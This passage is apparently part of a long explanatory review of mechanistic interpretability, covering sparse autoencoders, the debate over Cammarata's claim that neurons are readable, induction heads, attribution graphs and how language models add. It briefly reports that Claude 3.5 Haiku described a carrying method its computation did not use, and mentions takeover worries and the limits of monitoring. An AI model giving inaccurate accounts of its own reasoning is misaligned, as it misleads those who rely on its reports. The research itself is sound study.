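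The scheme fails when a dog and a heart appear together. Their two directions add up to the point (0.19, 0.59), which gives readings of 0.19 for "dog", 0.19 for "heart" and 0.62 for "apple". After the subtraction only "apple" is left, even though the picture contains a dog and a heart and no apple.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 2% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present half the time, the figure is 84%, and the arrangement is useless. Superposition therefore makes sense only for features that are rarely active together, but most things in the world rarely occur together. For example, few sentences are about both DNA and the Golden Gate Bridge.

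Larger layers can also represent far more features. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 neurons typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 in magnitude, so a network can fit in many more than 1,000 features before the interference between them adds up.

If networks store features this way, which features share a neuron matters little, because many other arrangements would have worked as well. The readable parts would be the directions, and researchers would have to find those first.

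### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that revealed the missing curve detectors, tries to recover these directions from recorded activations. The researchers first run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer at every token (a word or piece of a word). Each record is a list x of n numbers. The autoencoder converts it into a longer list f of m numbers, and then converts f back into an approximation of x:

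f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of the matrix W_d is a direction in the space of activations, and together the m columns are the dictionary. The number fᵢ is the amount of item i in the mixture. Training adjusts both matrices to lower this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activation of the dictionary items, and the researchers choose λ to set its weight. They also fix the length of each column, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making f smaller and the columns longer to compensate.

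In the five-feature example, the activation for a dog is the point (1, 0). With the five directions as its dictionary, the autoencoder could write this point exactly as either 1 × dog or 1.62 × apple + 1.62 × snow. The penalty is λ for the first and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the readable answer. But for a dog and a heart together, the exact description with the smallest penalty is 0.62 × apple, so the autoencoder makes the same mistake as the network's later layers. The loss doesn't measure meaning, so the method relies on the hope that the directions that give the shortest mixtures will also make sense to people.

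That hope partly came true. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic applied the method to a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The method produced a dictionary of about 4,000 items, including much more specific ones, such as those for Arabic script and DNA sequences. A rater scored neurons and dictionary items on a scale up to 14. The median dictionary item scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which, as Cammarata explains, meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

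Anthropic moved on to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in 2024, with dictionaries of up to 34 million items. One item responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers held it at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The label therefore fit the item's effect on the output as well as the inputs it responded to. In the same year, Gorton used the method to split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

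At about the same time, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found shortcomings in a dictionary of 16 million items they had built for GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary had evidently left out information that GPT-4 uses.

The items also depend on the size of the dictionary. In Anthropic's small model, one item responded to base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, this item split into three, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Each level of detail is reasonable, so nobody can say how many features the network has. Training from a different random start also gives a different dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo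 and Belrose, 2025) compared dictionaries of about 131,000 items for the language model Llama 3 8B and found that they shared only about 30% of their items.

Labels can be unreliable too. Many items fire weakly on text that does not fit their label, and some do not fire on text that does. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes an item that seems to detect words starting with S but does not fire on "short". The dictionary has a separate item for "short", and if that item's direction also carries the information about the first letter, the S item does not need to fire, which reduces the penalty. A researcher who used the S item to monitor the model would have no warning of this exception.

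### Splitting the weights instead

A dictionary describes the values that pass through a layer. It does not show which weights produced them, and those weights are what a mechanistic description is about. Some researchers therefore split up the weights directly. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

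Each term detects one direction in its input (v) and adds one direction to its output (u). Many such sums give the same W, so the training procedure searches for one in which few terms matter on any one input. For each input, it shrinks the terms that seem unnecessary by random amounts and checks that the network's output stays the same. This recovered the right terms in small test networks whose mechanisms were already known. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) applies weight decomposition to a language model.

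The advantage is that the pieces add up to the real network almost exactly, whereas an autoencoder's reconstruction leaves a remainder. But the researcher still decides how large a change in output is acceptable and how strongly to favour short lists of terms. A piece of a weight matrix can also be as hard to name as a neuron.

By this time, several leading figures had low expectations for interpreting neural networks. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying in 2024 that he doubted, for fundamental reasons, that anyone would ever interpret what happens inside them. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* reports that Chris Olah has said a large part of what networks contain may be unobservable "dark matter".

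### The cat-and-car neuron reread

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, rejects the premise that neurons need untangling. He looked again at the images that most activate neuron 4e:55 and proposed that they share a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle narrows in a similar way.

It is easy to find a single description that covers a list of images after seeing them. Hyperdimensional gives the invented example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. To be useful, a description must also fit images that were not used to come up with it. The V shape does reasonably well on this test. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's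 face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds V-shaped flames, which a neuron for cats and cars would not be expected to respond to, and says that rounded shapes push the activation the other way.

According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the essay's revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. If so, the new reading of the neuron as a "V detector" is incomplete, and someone who used it to predict the neuron's response to an arbitrary V would probably make mistakes.

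The essay also withdraws evidence that had mattered more than the neuron. The 2020 paper showed a circuit in which a clean car detector in one layer seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons in the next. This looked like a direct observation of superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He adds that it was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another. Readers of the paper had good reason to think the circuit was not an isolated case.

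He proposes "recursive generalization" in place of superposition: a neuron starts by detecting one thing, and during training it extends to related things, then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination would baffle someone who saw only the finished neuron, but copies of the model saved during training show how it developed. When he retrained InceptionV1's original design and followed the neurons that were hardest to read, they too extended to related things.

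The two hypotheses differ over which features end up in the same neuron. Under superposition, the grouping is nearly arbitrary, though features interfere less if they seldom occur together. Under recursive generalization, a neuron's meanings are related, at least in how the network represents them. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's long review of the essay and the reactions to it, gives an example of how hard that relation can be to spot. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier language model that fired on "pr", base64 strings and some Bengali, and thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But the decoded strings contained words with "pr", and the translated Bengali also led back to "pr".

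A neuron can be ambiguous even if its meanings share a history. When the "iy" neuron is active, a researcher still has to read the text to know whether the network has detected two letters or a phrase about home repairs. Cammarata would treat this as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. That seems a fair description of how the neuron arose, but it does not remove the practical difficulty that led people to give up on neurons. It also does not account for the curve detectors that Gorton found only by combining neurons, which suggest that some features have no neuron of their own even in an early layer, where single neurons are clearest.

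### Whether newer vision models are easier to read

In 2020, the last layer of InceptionV1 seemed so incoherent that researchers hardly knew where to start interpreting it. Cammarata blames the network's design and weak tools. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all legible. The smaller versions have neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones have separate neurons for specific cars. This is the opposite of what one would expect from superposition, under which a network short of neurons should pack more unrelated things into each.

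Tests with human subjects suggest the opposite. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected well over 100,000 judgements on 767 units from nine models. Participants saw one set of images that strongly activated a unit and another set that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and people should do much better than that if they can learn from examples what a unit responds to.

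Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to read. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), and the latest ones appeared to do worse. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) later extended the study by replacing human participants with an automatic score that agreed well with people's answers, and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less readable units.

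These results do not flatly contradict the essay. The nine models differed in many ways, while the retrained InceptionV1 changed only the architecture. The test also rewards visual similarity, so a participant can pass without being able to name what the unit detects, and can fail on a unit whose theme is real but abstract. According to Head Topics, seeing the V shape took five seconds, but only after thousands of hours with the model. The participants had no such preparation and saw only a handful of images.

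Still, the participants had no stake in the answer, while the 99% figure is one researcher's judgement of a network he built himself. Running the same two-choice test on his retrained networks would show whether other people find them as readable as he does. Until somebody does that, the claim that architecture made the networks hard to read is plausible for InceptionV1 but doubtful for modern vision models in general.

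### From 1.7% to 90%

The figures that made the essay famous concern language models. In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically. By its most generous measure, about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, the essay estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

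A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In GPT-2 a neuron's activation can barely fall below zero, so only the positive side matters. The neurons in Qwen models compute a product of two weighted sums, g and u:

a = SiLU(g) · u

SiLU(g) is close to zero when g is negative and close to g when g is large and positive. The first sum therefore acts mostly as a gate that decides whether the neuron activates, and the second can make the activation strongly positive or strongly negative. Positive and negative activations push the rest of the network in opposite directions and can have separate meanings.

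It makes sense to label a neuron's positive and negative poles separately, but doing so changes the count. A neuron that responds to legal terms with positive activations and to recipes with negative ones would count as two clean poles but as one mixed neuron. If 90% of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would be clean at both poles.

The change from 1.7% to 70% concerns the same model, so the issue there is the different standard, not poles. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 read text that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. A model then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the neuron counted as interpretable if the predictions matched well enough. The recent audit's standard is whether the neuron has one main meaning. A neuron can meet this standard and still fail the 2023 test. Curve detectors, for example,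 respond to curves, but "detects curves" does not predict their activations closely. Applying the new standard in 2023 would have produced some of the increase. The random choice of 500 neurons is a much smaller concern, since it would move the 70% by only about four points either way.

According to a footnote in the essay, the share of neurons with "one main job" also depends heavily on how the person or program doing the counting makes the count. It varies with the layer, with how weak an activation must be before it is ignored, and with what counts as one thing, for example whether closely related idioms in two languages do. Including weak activations usually widens the theme. The neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and his associates, and the neuron for the Titanic to other voyages and to steam engines.

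Errors can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. The audit tool used only the text before each activation, so it reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron when the neuron was predicting the word "boat". Cammarata examined small samples more closely, counting only strong activations, and estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He considers all these percentages rough, and says he included one because early readers felt lost without it. thezvi likewise warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

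At least part of the increase reflects much better tools than researchers had in 2023, rather than a change of definition. These tools include language models that can propose a theme, search for counterexamples and try again. Cammarata describes one neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. A person skimming twenty snippets of text might well have called that neuron unreadable.

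### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports. He called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. His objection matters for the 90% figure because a loose enough definition of "related" would let almost any neuron count as having a single meaning.

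Nanda's other worry would remain even if every neuron had a perfect label. He says it may be possible to understand part of what a neuron does, but it will be hard to guarantee that the picture is complete. In a deliberately silly example in Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Similarly, in the example of five features in two neurons, the combination of activations meant "apple", though neither neuron did on its own.

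Other reactions concerned the scale of the claims. Employees at OpenAI had called the essay a major moment in scientific history, but thezvi quotes Evžen Wybitul's observation that the excitement came mostly from people outside interpretability. Researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, were saying that it was "fine". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Both comments appeared in an MIT Technology Review article, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises.

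Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, answered the essay with a parable and did not accept its conclusions, according to IBTimes UK. thezvi interprets him as slightly less pessimistic than before. A small change is sensible if the worry is about what a very capable system would do, since labelling a system's neurons does not come close to explaining its plans.

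Cammarata has conceded part of this. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. But he argues that a whole network may be easier to understand than a selected part of it, because every neuron that researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. The comparison is attractive but imperfect, since a crossword has a known grid and a single solution. The essay itself also describes its hopes for the near future as highly speculative.

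### Tests that came after the essay

Goodfire published the promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. They make a more careful claim than the essay does. They say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions, which a short description can capture.

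"One meaning" is a loose term, so the paper tests each description by what it lets someone predict. Research agents, which are language models that run their own experiments, described each neuron in the study. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the description "American places" would do nearly as well as "Colorado", because few random passages mention any American places. Passages about Utah would be a harder comparison.

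Two other tests are more demanding. In the first, the researchers silenced a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had simulated token by token from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, at least where the neuron was strongly active. In the second, agents used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Vague or mistaken descriptions would be unlikely to produce such text. These results answer much of Nanda's first objection for strong activations, which the paper defines as roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range.

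They give less information about the rest of the range, which some would ignore on the grounds that weak activations hardly matter. At every step, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons in the blocks chosen for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They left one further block, which processes every token, untouched.

Working independently on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied neurons by their outputs. Whatever causes a neuron to fire, it adds a multiple of the same list of numbers to the running total that later layers read. One neuron in layer 28 fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to produce "John", although the prompts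 seem unrelated and the automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is good evidence that neurons don't combine concepts arbitrarily, because it doesn't depend on how loosely anyone groups a neuron's inputs. It also suggests that many earlier labels described a neuron's inputs when they should have described its output.

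Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly represented related concepts. Because facts are spread out in this way, labelling each neuron does not show where a fact is stored, and a researcher who wants to explain one answer has to follow many neurons at once.

Larger models appear to need more neurons per token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, repeated the removal test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep at each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models got larger. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has so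 many more neurons than the smallest that it still needs about twenty times as many per token.

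## From word statistics to circuits in language models

Even a complete set of neuron labels would not show the steps a language model takes from a prompt to its next word. Few people would ask for those steps when a model continues "once upon a" with "time", because it is enough to know that the phrase is very common in its training text. Researchers have measured how many predictions can be explained this way.

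### How far counting words gets

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. To predict the next token with n-grams, you look up the last few tokens in the training text and count what came after them:

P(t after context C) = (times t follows C) / (times C occurs)

If "upon a" occurs 1,000 times in a text and "time" comes next in 900 of them, an n-gram model predicts "time" with probability 0.9. This method fails for long contexts, because most strings of eight or ten tokens in a new text never occurred in the text used for counting. The usual remedy, back-off, drops the earliest tokens until the remaining string is one that occurred in the counted text.

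Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used a more flexible set of 378 rules. Each rule takes up to seven preceding tokens and keeps, drops or ignores the identity of each one. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows exactly those three words, and another counts what follows "the dog". A third allows any word in the middle, so it pools "the tired dog" with "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". Nguyen trained a transformer on simple children's stories, ran it on 100 new ones, and for every token picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's.

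The best rule and the transformer had the same top choice 79% of the time. For a larger transformer trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. After "Roxy loved to" in one story, the model and the rule both predicted "play", but the actual next word was "climb".

These figures overstate how well the rules match the transformer, since Nguyen chose each rule after seeing what the transformer predicted. A single back-off rule, fixed in advance, matched the transformer's top choice only 57% of the time on the stories and 44% on Wikipedia, where seven tokens of context worked no better than four. Predictions with the same top choice can also assign different probabilities. On Wikipedia, you would have to move about 39% of the probability, on average, to turn the best rule's prediction into the transformer's.

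Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description rather than an explanation. They describe what a prediction looks like but can't be used to work out which rule will fit next, and much of the transformer's skill may lie in choosing the rule. The description is still informative, because when he trained the same model five times with the data in a different order each time, the predictions that stayed the same tended to be close to some simple rule, even for rare contexts.

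*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) avoids the problem of choosing rules afterwards by fitting one formula to all of a model's predictions. The formula estimates a word's log-probability from how common the word is, how likely it is given the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words. The paper applies it to over 1,400 saved copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two non-transformer designs.

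Early in training, the formula explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. That share then fell, though after the first few steps it never dropped below half. It fell most in the largest models, as they began to beat the smaller ones on benchmarks. This suggests that word statistics describe a model worst where it is most useful. The largest of these models is small by current standards, so the share for a frontier model may well be lower.

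One reason for the shortfall is that these statistics are poor at tracking who did what. The similarity measure averages over the preceding words, so "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" come out the same. Language models keep them apart. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, approximated a model's activations at the end of such a sentence with a sum of three products, each combining a word with its role:

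activations ≈ W(actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object) + b

Here ⊗ multiplies every number in the word's list by every number in the role's list. The formula explained over 60% of the variance in three language models, and probes could read the subject and the object accurately. All the sentences followed one template, so it is unclear how well this would work on ordinary text.

Even where word counts predict a language model's output well, some of the model's weights must produce that pattern. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found small sets of weights in transformers that are necessary and sufficient for predicting the next token from the current one alone. This explains a statistical regularity by a mechanism, but someone who only wants to forecast the output can keep using the table of counts.

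### Copying what came next last time

Language models make some predictions that no table built from the training text could supply. Suppose a story introduces a creature called a blicket and says "The blicket sat on the mat. The blicket". A good guess for the next word is "sat", although "blicket sat" may never have appeared in the training text. Language models make this guess with induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied in 34 transformers.

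An attention head decides, at each position in the text, which earlier positions to take information from. It compares a list of numbers from the current position i, the query qᵢ, with a list from each position j up to that point, the key kⱼ:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ

The head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by taking e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If one position out of nine has a score of 5 and the others have 0, it gets about 95% of the weight. The head then copies a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one.

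Induction takes two heads in different layers. The first always looks one position back and records which token it finds there. For the sentence "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", that leaves the following notes:

| Position | Token | Note left by the first head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The | (none) |
| 2 | cat | comes after "The" |
| 3 | sat | comes after "cat" |
| 4 | on | comes after "sat" |
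| 5 | the | comes after "on" |
| 6 | mat | comes after "the" |
| 7 | . | comes after "mat" |
| 8 | The | comes after "." |
| 9 | cat | comes after "The" |

At position 9, the second head uses "cat" as its query and finds a matching note at position 3. It copies the token there, which raises the score of "sat". Once the model has produced "sat", the same search leads to position 4 and "on", and the model can repeat the whole sentence this way. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer would not be enough, because the first "sat" and the second "cat" share no information until the first head has added its note.

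This procedure doesn't depend on the particular words, so it works equally well for "blicket". You could also describe the behaviour from outside with the rule "if a word comes up again, expect whatever followed it last time". Knowing the mechanism also lets researchers explain why single-layer models lack the ability and choose which heads to remove to test the account.

In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced the benefit of earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this benefit by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models of every size with more than one layer, most of the benefit appeared during a short stage early in training, at the same time as the induction heads. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the benefit shifted too. They proposed that induction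 heads might be responsible for most of what large models learn from a prompt, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

Later experiments removed induction heads from somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Artificial sequences are close to the ideal task for an induction head, though, so these results don't show that the heads account for most of the models' performance on ordinary prompts.

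Copying one token at a time also can't explain translation, where a word may have three tokens in French and two in English. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words. They patched the output of one head at a time into a prompt where the word had not appeared, and checked whether the word's second token became more likely. A head that raises the chance of a token two steps ahead is probably carrying the whole word. The heads that did this most strongly attended to the end of the word being copied, whereas ordinary induction heads attend to the next token to copy.

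Removing the token-copying heads left Llama-2-7b unable to repeat nonsense, but it could still translate a list of words. Without the word-copying heads, it got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but repeated nonsense as well as before. With 32 token-copying heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it had been asked to copy. Llama-3-8b, treated the same way, rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression with the same meaning. The split was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, and some heads seem to do both jobs.

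Researchers have therefore extended the 2022 account without overturning it. But Feucht and colleagues identified the word-copying heads by their effects. Researchers still have to work out the part of the algorithm by which a head packs a whole word into one list of numbers and later layers unpack it.

### Tracing a single answer

Researchers found induction heads by studying one behaviour for a long time. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method meant to trace the steps behind almost any short answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described it in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt.

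The researchers first build a replacement model by training a second network to imitate the original's blocks of neurons. It uses features, most of which are inactive on any given input. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this network has to reproduce what the neurons compute, so the connections between its features stand in for steps of the computation. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. The replacement model for Haiku has 30 million features.

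The imitation is far from perfect. In a smaller test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement by adding the difference between it and the original at every layer, as "error" terms. They also fix the attention weights at the values from the original run. With these corrections the output is exactly right, and the total input to each feature becomes a plain sum:

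input to feature t = Σ (activation of earlier feature s × weight from s to t) + errors

Each term in the sum becomes an arrow in the graph. The program then drops the arrows and features that matter least. A researcher groups similar features by hand and labels the groups. For a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin".

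Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers test its predictions on the original. They turn a group of features down or up and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When they swapped the "Texas" features for ones for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as a step towards naming the capital, which the correct answer alone could not have shown.

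In the most surprising example, the researchers gave Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, whereas a model that predicts one token at a time might be expected to pick a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. The planned word also shaped the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote one that ended in "green".

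The model could have produced the original line by improvising or by planning, and a reader cannot tell which from the finished poem. This is one of the clearer cases of a mechanism revealing something that a behavioural description leaves open. But it is also a success that Lindsey and colleagues chose to publish. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then a graph captures only part of what happens in the model.

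Some of the failures occur because the features miss parts of the computation, which end up in error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also holds the attention weights fixed. On "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a graph could therefore show that the earlier "sat" contributed to the answer, but not why a head attended to it, which is the main thing to explain about induction. The work is also slow, since a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person a few hours.

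### Three accounts of addition

Addition is a good test of whether large models use principled algorithms, because we know the right answers and how people get them. Small transformers trained only on modular addition used rotation on circles. Large language models learn ordinary addition from general text, and researchers have proposed three accounts of how they add.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue for an algorithm much like the one in the small networks. They found that three mid-sized models store a number a on a helix, a line that winds around like a spring:

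a → (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first value grows with the number, and each circle records the number's remainder when divided by that circle's period. For 36 + 59, on the circle with period 10, 36 lies at 6/10 of a turn and 59 at 9/10. Adding the angles gives one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5, the last digit of 95. Patching confirmed that the models' answers depend on the helix. But the researchers could not find the individual neurons that carry out the rotation, so they inferred this central step partly from the helix's shape.

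In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at neurons and concluded that language models don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic. They describe a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the problem and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. For example, one neuron might respond when the sum is between 90 and 100 and another when it ends in 5. Neither gives the answer by itself, but both raise the score of 95.

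Lindsey and colleagues' account of Haiku lies between these two. In the attribution graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum at around 92, and another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, which the graph did not show. A model's description of its own method is also an output, and this one would have misled anyone who relied on it.

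The helix is a principled algorithm, since one short formula covers every pair of numbers, whereas a full description of the bag of heuristics would have to list every pattern in it. The split between the two paths in Haiku is also principled, because an estimate that is off by less than 5 and the correct last digit always determine the sum. The exact path relies on memorised combinations of digits, but so does the school method, where children learn 6 + 9 = 15 by heart.

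These accounts may conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is responding to one position on the circle with period 10, and a neuron that responds to a range is responding to a stretch of the line. The helix may describe how the model stores numbers, while the heuristics describe how single neurons read them. If so, someone who knew the helix could derive many of the heuristics, and the list of separate heuristics would be much shorter than it looks.

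That reading depends on the models computing with the shapes researchers find. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested this for two-digit addition and multiplication. They used the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had reported the helix, and read the activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. For each quantity, such as an operand, a carry or the last digit of the answer, they asked whether a probe can find it, what shape its values form, whether the shape belongs to that quantity or to a related one, and whether removing the shape changes the model's answer.

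Before any adjustment of the activations, the probe succeeded in 89% of cases, where a case is one quantity at one layer of one model. In nearly all the cases where the researchers could fit shapes, the best fit was either a torus, which combines two circles, or a helix whose radius changes with the number, which they call a ribbon. This finding refines the helix account.

The results on ownership are less favourable. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 comes from 3 × 7 = 21, so a model that represents 21 will seem to represent the digit 1 even if it has no separate representation of that digit. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related quantities and fitted the shapes again. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the shape did not get stronger, and they classified the shape as inherited from a related quantity. Neither the answer's digits nor the carries ever had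 a shape of their own. Only 46 cases passed all four tests.

That number is low partly because the tests are strict. An inherited shape is expected for a quantity that follows directly from another, such as the last digit in the example. Removing a shape lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, and inherited shapes affected the answer about as often as owned ones, so the models do use this geometry. But finding a neat circle for the last digit does not show that the model has a separate step for computing it.

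More recent evidence from neurons favours a shared algorithm, at least in one model. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes how another group, which includes Feucht, found 28 neurons that add in base 10 in a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The neurons fall into sets with different periods, as one would expect if they work with circles. The model uses them for plain sums and also for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Llama seems to find the month six months after August with its ordinary addition, although it would be natural to count in twelves, as a clock does. This reuse would be unexpected if the model relied on a bag of unrelated heuristics.

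### Circuits made of the model's own neurons

The 28 neurons are part of the model itself, while the features in an attribution graph belong to an imitation of it. Until recently, most researchers accepted the imitation because they thought neuron circuits would be too large and tangled to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They studied how a model makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the keys are". According to Shilov and colleagues, their neuron circuits were as small and as faithful as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. They also found groups of neurons for intermediate steps in adding numbers, finding antonyms across languages, and answering questions that need two facts.

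All of these studies began with a task that people had chosen. A researcher who looks for an addition circuit may find one, but this doesn't show how much of the model's everyday work such circuits cover. Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, therefore let the model's activity determine the groups. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and scored each neuron's influence on the model's top prediction:

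influence = | h × ∂ log p / ∂h |

Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the predicted token. The score estimates how much the prediction would change if the neuron were silent. As a check, the researchers found that the 40 neurons in the relevant layer with the highest scores on plain sums included 17 of the 28 known addition neurons.

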